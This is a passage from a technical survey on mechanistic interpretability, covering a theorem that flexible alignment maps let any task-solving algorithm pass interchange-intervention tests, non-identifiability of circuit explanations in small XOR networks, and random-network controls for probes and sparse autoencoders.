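The theorem covers interchange interventions, including ones that take a value from a run that has itself received a transplant. It states that some alignment map exists under which every such intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The map has no freedom at either end of the network. It leaves the inputs as they are, and the network's answer is always the output with the highest probability. Only the hidden layers can take on new coordinates. The proof assumes the following:

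- The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. Text qualifies, because every passage is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
- No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes that answer the clear winner.
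- The network has room for the algorithm. It needs a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Nothing in this list connects the network's inner workings to the algorithm's steps. The two only have to agree on the right answers.

The proof assumes that no layer loses information. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random starting weights, even though ReLU turns every negative number into 0. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability 0 when weights are drawn from a continuous range. This argument treats weights and activations as numbers with unlimited precision, and it does not cover trained models. To check the small trained networks in their experiments, the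 researchers ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a network, repeated the test with ten random seeds, and never saw two inputs produce the same activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in a language model whose final layer is too narrow for some tokens ever to be the top prediction, but earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

### The idea of the proof

A toy example shows how the map is built. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits, $a$ and $b$, are equal. The algorithm being tested copies $a$ into a variable $V$ and then outputs whether $V = b$. The network has a hidden layer of two neurons, which hold (1, 0) on the input 00, (2, 0) on 11, (−1, 0) on 01 and (−2, 0) on 10. The later layers read only the first neuron and output "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. So the network has already computed the answer by this layer, and the later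 layers don't use $a$ separately.

We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. The alignment map sends each of the four points to a pair of coordinates that both equal its input's number, so the point for 10 becomes (3, 3). The researcher assigns the first coordinate to $V$, reading 1 and 2 as $a = 0$ and 3 and 4 as $a = 1$, and leaves the second as the spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the whole input.

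Transplanting $V$ from 10 into 00 gives the coordinates (3, 1). No input produces this combination, so the researcher can still choose which activations it stands for. The combination also identifies both inputs, and therefore the output the algorithm requires. $V$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the output should be "no". The researcher can let (3, 1) stand for any unused point where the first neuron is negative, such as (−3, 0). The same procedure works for every other transplant, as in these four cases.

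| Base | Source | Coordinates after transplant | $V$ | $b$ | Required answer | Activations assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | no | (−3, 0) |
| 00 | 01 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | yes | (3, 0) |
| 01 | 10 | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | yes | (4, 0) |
| 11 | 01 | (2, 4) | 0 | 1 | no | (−4, 0) |

There are sixteen ways to choose a base and a source. In four, the base and source are the same input, so nothing changes. The other twelve produce new combinations, and the researcher assigns each one a point on the correct side of zero. The algorithm scores 100%, although the network never compares $V$ with $b$. The researcher made that comparison when choosing the twelve points. With different choices, the same network would pass as implementing an algorithm that stores $b$, or one that stores whether both digits are 1.

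The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable and each coordinate can be any real number, some map lets each coordinate on its own identify the layer's complete state. Transplants add only countably many new combinations, and each needs an unused set of activations that leads to the required output. Enough such sets always exist because a small change in the activations changes the output probabilities only slightly, so any state in which one output is clearly the most probable lies in a region of uncountably many states with the same most probable output. The spare coordinate carries a record of the variables computed so far into the next layer, where the construction starts again. In runs without a transplant, the map cannot change the answer, so the proof relies on the assumption that the network solves the task.

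The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as "a form of extreme overfitting". They ran experiments to find out how close ordinary training would come to a perfect map.

### Fitting flexible maps to small networks

Their main experiments used hierarchical equality, with lists of four numbers in place of shapes. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of cases correctly. The researchers tested three algorithms. The first was the pairwise algorithm. The second compared only the first pair as a separate step and did everything else at once. The third stored the first object before computing the answer. The researchers also tried three kinds of alignment map: whole neurons, rotations,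 and reversible neural networks, which can represent much more complicated functions.

With rotations as maps, the scores for both algorithms that compare the first pair fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. With reversible networks as maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Only the rotation results suggest that the network makes the comparison early and no longer holds it in usable form by the third layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights, where always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

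The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. A follow-up experiment suggests that the reversible networks were too small to represent it. A map trained on only 1,000 interventions scored over 99% on them, but one trained on 1,280,000 never got above 55%, even on its own training data. The trained network separates different objects only slightly. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states that did not. So maps of moderate size will probably fit fewer algorithms than the theorem suggests.

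A further experiment gave stronger evidence against flexible maps, because the researchers knew which algorithm they had trained each network to follow. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects in the second pair match and those in at least one other pair do too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, checks whether the second and third pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches, checks whether the first or third pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that its second layer would follow the first algorithm, and another so that its second layer would follow the second. With rotations as maps, each network's own algorithm scored 100% in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network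 and 65% in the other. With reversible networks as maps, the wrong algorithm scored as well as the right one, or almost as well. The test inputs were not used to train the maps, so memorisation cannot explain these scores.

### Untrained language models

The same researchers then studied indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable that records the order of the names. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" follows the pattern ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. If Mary were the giver, the pattern would be ABAB and the algorithm would output the second name.

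The models tested have 31 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn this task. But with reversible networks as maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes almost perfectly. It also fitted the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, though with lower scores. The 410-million-parameter model begins to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

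A model that cannot do a task can still score nearly 100% on interchange-intervention accuracy, because the score leaves out ordinary runs, in which nothing is transplanted. Transplanting from one sentence into another creates a new combination of coordinates, which a flexible map can send to activations that yield the right name. If a sentence supplied its own transplant, the activations would stay the same and the untrained model would give its usual poor answer. The exact definition of causal abstraction includes ordinary runs, so these models fail it, and the theorem does not apply to them either. The Pythia experiment exposes a weakness of interchange-intervention accuracy, which researchers can partly repair by also reporting the model's accuracy on the task.

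The near-perfect scores also depended on familiar names. In the main experiment, the training and test sets for the map shared no sentences, but their names overlapped. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. For the trained model, reversible networks still gave a perfect score and rotations a reasonably high one. This control distinguished a model that does the task from one that does not, without limiting the map's complexity. It would not necessarily distinguish between two algorithms for a task the model can do. In the experiment with three pairs, flexible maps fitted the wrong algorithm on new inputs too.

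### Restricting the maps to rotations

The obvious remedy is to go back to linear maps. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable numbers, and fixing them determines the position of every state. The proof depends on assigning each new combination separately to a convenient point, which a rotation doesn't allow. Restricting the maps this way makes sense if networks store variables along directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to believe the hypothesis holds for the variable they are studying.

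A search limited to rotations can also fail to find the variable it is looking for. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition. The researchers paired problems that differed in the carry entering one column, and trained a rotation so that swapping the chosen coordinates would swap the carries. On new problems, the answer changed to exactly the predicted number in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. The carry may not exist as a separate variable at that point in the model, it may exist in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the search may have missed it.

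Researchers disagree about how often variables take such a form. Sutter and colleagues list several findings that count against the linear hypothesis, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Rotations can still handle some of these cases. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can give that plane two separate coordinates, and transplanting both transfers the day. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn proposed a reading of the hypothesis in 2024 that allows a feature to have several dimensions as long as it behaves linearly under addition and scaling. The recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as a magnitude are harder to handle.

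The Pythia results offer some support for linearity, since rotations fitted the algorithm only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot formalise it. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution. Relying on linear maps also risks circularity, because a method that allows only linear maps can find only linear variables, so its successes cannot be used as evidence that variables are usually linear.

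*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a reversible non-linear map on pairs of prompts, one with a feature and one without it. The map learns coordinates for the feature, and copying their values from one prompt's run into the other's transfers the feature. Such a map might find variables that rotations miss. But a high score would need to be checked as Sutter and colleagues did, by repeating the test on an untrained model and on content that the map did not see in training.

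### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. A similar proposal came up years earlier in a dispute over probes. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn to compute a variable from any activations that still identify the input, so its success may reveal more about the probe than about the network. Some researchers responded by measuring how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the probe together with its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled on an answer.

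A penalty for complexity would rule out the map in the proof. With $n$ inputs and a single variable, the map has to place $n(n-1)$ new combinations, or about ten billion for 100,000 sentences. But the penalty has to apply to the map, not just to the algorithm. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that a network has an algorithm, in a useful sense, only if the algorithm is much more compact than the network. Without some such condition, the complete list of the network's matrices could count as its algorithm. The requirement is sensible for explanations, but every algorithm in the experiments above would easily meet it, including the wrong ones, because the map performs so much of the computation that the algorithms can be short.

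Choosing how heavily to penalise complex maps is harder, because the definition of causal abstraction does not specify how much accuracy an extra layer must add to be justified. The Pythia results suggest comparing models instead of looking for a universal threshold, since a map of one or two layers was enough after training but not before it. Comparing two algorithms in the same model is less straightforward, because the correct one may need the more complex map. In one of the tasks with three pairs, the score for linear maps rose and then fell during training, while the score for reversible networks stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network first encoded the algorithm's variables simply and later encoded them non-linearly. If so, a complexity penalty would count against the correct explanation at the end of training.

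*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* limits the maps differently, by defining a network's representations through linear maps that never make a vector longer. These maps cannot magnify small differences, such as those of 0.0003 in the small network, into large ones. This limit fits the idea that variables that matter to the network should be easy to read. The paper acknowledges that a given network and a given algorithm may still align in several ways.

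Researchers could also try to keep transplants close to the states that ordinary inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far transplants fell from the ordinary distribution in 30 trained alignments, to see how that distance related to accuracy on unfamiliar data. Keeping the distance small may be good practice, but the theorem would still hold. In the toy case, the researcher could place every new "no" point extremely close to (−1, 0), where the network already answers "no". The general proof allows the same placement near any ordinary state for which one output scores clearly highest.

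### Matching the parts of the algorithm

The definitions so far compare the effects of interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, add a stricter notion that also compares the mechanisms behind those effects. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by how they fit together. In their framework, every step of the algorithm must correspond to a particular arrangement of components in the network. If $c$ is the algorithm's step, $\pi(c)$ the matching part of the network, and $\tau$ the translation from network values to algorithm values, the condition is

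$$c \circ \tau = \tau \circ \pi(c)$$

where $\circ$ means that the process on the right happens first. Translating the values and then carrying out the step must give the same result as letting that part of the network run and then translating.

This captures much of what was wrong with the shortcut circuit. It has no component that compares $B_1$ with $B_2$, so its components do not carry out the pairwise algorithm.

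However, the condition gives this result only if the researcher looks for components before changing the variables. Once relabelling turns $D_1$ and $D_2$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$, the circuit's rules in the new variables are exactly those of the pairwise algorithm, so every step has a match. Researchers who require components to correspond must therefore still limit the map. It is also unclear how much the condition would exclude in practice. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction satisfy it.

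### Keeping variables in separate blocks

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, offer a more principled boundary between acceptable and unacceptable changes of coordinates. They start from mathematical results on block identifiability. According to these results, a learning method can recover groups of coordinates that belong together under certain assumptions about how data arise, even though the coordinates inside each group remain arbitrary. For example, two trained models may describe an object's position with different numbers, yet both keep the position separate from everything else.

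Suppose each variable of an algorithm corresponds to one such block. Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction of this kind exactly when it consists of reversible changes within the blocks, followed by a reordering of coordinates. The changes within a block can be arbitrarily non-linear, but the guarantee does not cover changes that mix blocks.

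Their simplest example of mixing has two binary variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The new coordinates are $Y_1$, which is 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, and $Y_2 = X_2$. This loses no information, because $X_1$ is 1 exactly when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ differ. But setting $X_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $Y_2$ into $Y_1$, so an intervention that used to fix a variable has become a small computation that depends on the state of the system. The relabelling of the shortcut circuit mixed its variables in almost the same way, and the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof goes further by storing the entire state in every coordinate.

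The guarantee covers all abstractions built on the given blocks, but a particular abstraction may still hold after some mixing between blocks. For instance, if the algorithm depends only on whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, flipping both together does not affect it, even if a variable from another block determines when they flip.

This only partly answers the theorem, because Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks, the algorithm and a correct abstraction are already known, and ask which changes would leave that abstraction intact. In a language model, the difficulty is finding the blocks. Their experiment also used favourable conditions. They trained eleven small networks, one as a reference and ten as possible recipients, to compress and reconstruct artificial data with a known two-block structure. The reference and four of the others reconstructed the data well enough to keep, and edits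 designed for the reference transferred to those four with little error. The researchers list recovering blocks and abstractions from data, and testing the approach on real networks, among the open problems.

### Accepting a weak claim

Someone could also accept the theorem and conclude that implementing an algorithm is easy, much as Geiger and colleagues do for the shortcut circuit. The claim that a network implements an algorithm in this weak sense is true and has some content, because in the toy case the map specifies which activations to insert to make the network answer as though $a$ had a different value.

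But the claim does not support the usual explanation that the network answers as it does because it carries out these steps. In the toy network, later layers never use $a$ by itself. The theorem also implies that, for networks meeting its assumptions, "implements this algorithm under some reversible map" tells us no more than "gives the same answers as this algorithm". Both statements are true of every algorithm that solves the task, so neither gives a reason to prefer one of these algorithms over another.

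A claim that specifies which maps are allowed avoids this problem. "The pairwise algorithm fits this layer under rotations, and its rival does not" is a substantive finding that others can check and that could have turned out false. It remains true even if both algorithms fit under more flexible maps. Whether it also shows how the network works depends on whether rotations are the right maps for that network, which the theorem does not establish. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best pursued through generalisation and prediction. The experiment with new names supports their view, since the untrained model passed with the original names but failed with the new ones.

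### The wrong cause under a simple map

Limiting the map does not remove every problem. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a valid abstraction that uses only individual variables and still misidentifies the cause of an output.

The network in the puzzle has two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. An intermediate variable, $X_3$, copies $X_1$, and the output, $X_5$, copies $X_3$. $X_2$ has no effect on the output. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. In the proposed algorithm, $Y_1$ determines $Y_2$, which determines the output, $Y_3$. Let $Y_2$ correspond to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to $X_5$, but let $Y_1$ correspond to $X_2$ rather than $X_1$.

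The algorithm and the network agree at each step on both permitted inputs. Setting $Y_2$ to 1 in the algorithm gives the output 1, and so does setting $X_3$ to 1 in the network. The abstraction passes every test and is therefore valid, and a reader would conclude from it that $X_2$ causes the output. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

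One commenter replied that any causal abstraction depends on the set of inputs considered. If an abstraction holds on finitely many inputs, one can always construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs but for which the abstraction fails on a new one. The post's author agreed and thought that researchers should pay more attention to the assumptions that would exclude such cases. But the author's complaint was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two original inputs, where all its predictions are correct.

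Another reply was that explanations with a narrow range are still worth having, because models sometimes learn methods that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on specially constructed ones. An explanation of the typical behaviour would then just need to include the condition $X_1 = X_2$. The author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, since a reader who knew the condition would still name the wrong input as the cause.

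The stricter condition from Lorenz and Tull detects the error if $X_1$ and $X_2$ count as separate variables, because no component of the network leads from $X_2$ to $X_3$. But the post also allows the reader to treat the two inputs as a single variable with two possible values. The component that leads from this combined variable to $X_3$ then matches the algorithm's first step on both permitted inputs, so the condition no longer detects the error.

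In a network this small, running the input (1, 0) is enough to answer the question. This is harder in a language model, because the researcher has to notice which properties of the inputs always occur together. In Wang and colleagues' template sentences, for example, the two ways of picking out the indirect object always coincide.

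## Experiments on systems whose mechanism is known or can be enumerated

A proof that wrong explanations can pass a test doesn't show how often they pass in practice. One way to find out is to try a method on a system people already understand and see whether it leads to the same understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I.

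### A microprocessor with every wire visible

The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on their work gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor while the chip runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games like an animal's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods. They studied the wiring, damaged single transistors, and looked for patterns in the activity of individual transistors and of the whole chip.

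They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit adds the contents of two registers, which are one-byte stores. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

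None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", some of which corresponded to real functions such as storing a bit or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting revealed little about how the processor works. The damage experiments were more misleading. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be a mistake to infer that some are specific to Donkey Kong, and the pattern would probably not extend to a fourth game.

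Ablation in a language model has the same weakness. Jonas and Kording thought the damage experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often come close to this by choosing prompts that differ in only one respect. They can also propose an algorithm and test it with interchange interventions, which the chip study did not attempt. The study is therefore better evidence against inferring function from damage and correlations than against causal abstraction.

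### Every explanation of a network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could check every explanation of a given kind. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They counted how many explanations of this network get a perfect score on the field's criteria.

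They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, working forward from the inputs. An activation counts as 1 above some threshold and as 0 below it, and a gate is acceptable if it gives the neuron's value from the values of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. This is an undercount, because the search ignored variables spread over several neurons.

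The researchers also tried the opposite strategy. They wrote down two candidate algorithms, then searched all groups of neurons for places where the intermediate results might be. Both algorithms reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network, excluding those that were only narrower versions of others.

The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are again too low, because the researchers had time to check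 only circuits that omitted a substantial part of the network.

Training a network to compute more logic gates at once from the same two inputs reduced the number of explanations per gate, up to four gates. Adding a fifth and sixth made no significant difference. The networks had three neurons per hidden layer, and a likely reason for the decline is that each added task leaves less spare capacity for the others. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than a network of the same size that computes only XOR. But they are also vastly larger, and these experiments cannot show whether size or the number of tasks has the greater effect at that scale.

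Training to a much lower error only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, so they cut it at the first three-neuron layer and searched the part after the cut, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit that works for the first part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that the ambiguity is not limited to artificial inputs of 0 and 1, but it is weak evidence about scale because the part they searched was as small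 as the XOR networks.

### Two explanations of one circuit

These large counts do not show how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer. Two of the interpretations give the same account of the first layer, where one neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1" and the other computes "both inputs are 0". They differ in the second layer, whose neurons we can call $U$ and $V$.

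The thresholds in the list show that $U$'s activation is lowest when the inputs differ, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. $V$'s is lowest when both are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when they differ. A logic gate has only two values, so anyone who interprets these neurons as gates has to choose where to divide the range of activations.

| Inputs | $U$, cut at 0.151 | $V$, cut at 0.777 | $V$, cut at 0.987 | Correct output |
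|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first interpretation, $U$ computes whether the inputs are the same, and the output neuron negates $U$. $V$, cut at 0.777, only repeats that the inputs are not both 1, and the output neuron does not use it. On the second interpretation, $V$, cut at 0.987, computes whether the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies $V$ and does not use $U$. Both interpretations are correct on all four inputs, and in both, every neuron's value follows from the previous layer. But they differ on which neuron determines the answer.

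An interchange intervention could distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the network is running on the inputs 0 and 1, and a researcher replaces $U$ with its activation from the run on 0 and 0. If the output neuron negates $U$, the answer should change from 1 to 0. If it copies $V$, the answer should stay at 1. Both predictions could be wrong, since the output neuron may combine $U$ and $V$.

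The criterion for circuit interpretations misses the difference because it covers only the combinations of values that the four ordinary inputs produce. With $V$ cut at 0.987, $U$ and $V$ always have opposite values, so the combinations 0, 0 and 1, 1 never occur. There are four ways to assign outputs to these two combinations, and the list includes each as a separate interpretation. Part of the large total therefore comes from interpretations that differ only on combinations the ordinary inputs never produce.

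Interchange interventions were considerably stricter in the same network. Méloux and colleagues wrote 56 formulas for XOR using AND, OR and NOT, and only four mapped perfectly onto the network. These four form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in whether certain intermediate results are negated. The simpler pair checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The longer pair does the same and then checks again that at least one input is 1. The test therefore came close to identifying the algorithm, but it was less successful at locating it, because each of the simpler formulas fitted the network in two places and each of the longer ones in four.

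### Choosing the simplest explanation

Preferring the smallest circuit that works does not necessarily leave a single explanation. The circuit in the table was one of the 12 sparsest among the 59 perfect circuits in its network, and it still had 24 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

The preference for small circuits sometimes leads to the wrong answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of overdetermination, in which either of two pathways can produce the output alone. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1. The candidate explanations are the possible circuits: neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. Any node outside the circuit is set to 0.

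To compare them, the paper treats an explanation as something that answers questions about the network, including questions about interventions. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the questions of interest, $q(N)$ the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ a measure of the difference. The average error of $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

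For a given choice of questions, candidates and error measure, an explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Interchange-intervention accuracy equals $1 - L_\mu$ if the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and each wrong output counts as an error of 1.

If circuits are judged only on whether they predict the network's output on ordinary inputs, then $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both together all have zero error. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates the pair, which is the only candidate that describes the whole mechanism. $A$ and $B$ play identical roles, so no general preference for simplicity can decide between the two remaining candidates.

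More interventions solve the problem. If $X$ is 0 and a researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. The same intervention on $B$ eliminates the circuit containing only $A$, leaving the full pair as the only candidate. The interventions to add are easy to identify in this example, but in a large network, a second pathway may matter only on certain inputs, and the researcher doesn't know in advance where to look.

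### Whether there has to be one explanation

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who wants explanations only for predicting and controlling a model could likewise accept several.

But this defence applies only to explanations that agree about whatever the user wants to predict or control. The two interpretations in the table disagree about what happens when $U$ changes, so anyone who plans to edit the network needs to know which is right. If two explanations agree about the effects of every possible intervention, the choice between them may not matter in practice.

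A stronger view is that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to discover it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that supporters of this view need identifiability most, because evidence that fits several algorithms equally well cannot show which one the network implements. The paper does not try to refute the view itself.

### Networks that have learned nothing

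Researchers cannot enumerate the explanations of a large language model, but they can apply a method to a network known to lack the mechanism in question and check that the method finds nothing. The "dead salmons" of the paper's title refer to such a check in neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked activity in areas of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to give positive results by chance.

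*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model, after replacing all of its trained weights with random numbers. The randomised model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The paper uses four categories for what can go wrong in such cases:

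- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for running many tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations, and concludes that the network computes it.

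The correlations in the randomised BERT come from estimation error, and a standard correction would remove them. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and words like "awful" predict a good deal about a review.

The usual remedy is to compare a trained network with many random ones. Suppose that a method gives a score $T$ on the trained network and scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ randomised copies. The paper estimates the probability of scoring at least as high by chance as

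$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is about 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies in each. Probes for sentiment in the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies, although the later layers came closer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. The third task used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%,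 while the trained layers improved it slightly, so the trained layers clearly added something. A comparison with guessing would have wrongly attributed to the layers the information that the embeddings already contained.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding meaningful directions in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a recognisable concept. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one, then measure how well the description predicts when the latent is active.

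Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. One had the weights it started with before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones, and one of these two kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

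Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, scored a latent by writing a description of it and then judging whether marked words in new passages fitted the description. The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially in the larger models, while the control with inconsistent words stayed near chance. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations also often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones.

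The descriptions of random models could still be accurate. If a latent responds only to the word "river", "responds to the word river" is an accurate description, and a random transformer preserves enough information about its input for such latents to exist. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and this did not change much from layer to layer. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. A high average score therefore shows that latents are easy to describe, but not that the model learned or uses them.

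Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random transformers. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that a similar kind of score distinguished the two in single-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. They suggest that language may differ from chess because meaningful words are already rare and distinct in the input, so even a random network can pass on something interpretable.

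A randomised network is a good control only for claims about what training added, because it keeps the trained network's architecture and the structure of its inputs. Some random networks even have a real mechanism for the task. Méloux and colleagues found small untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and these also had several perfect explanations. Other controls may suit a particular claim better, such as randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a half-trained copy. A method that yields nothing on random networks may still yield the wrong algorithm on a trained one. The alignment maps that fitted untrained Pythia models would have failed a random-network control, but such a control would not help us choose between the two interpretations of the XOR circuit.

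### Networks with a planted algorithm

The opposite kind of control uses a network that researchers have built to implement a particular algorithm, which a good method should find. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is a compiler that produces such networks without training. It takes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do, and converts it into the weights of a transformer that runs the program exactly. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of transformers trained by gradient descent. The training objective favours weights for which interchange interventions have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts, and penalises effects on the output from parts outside the intended circuit.

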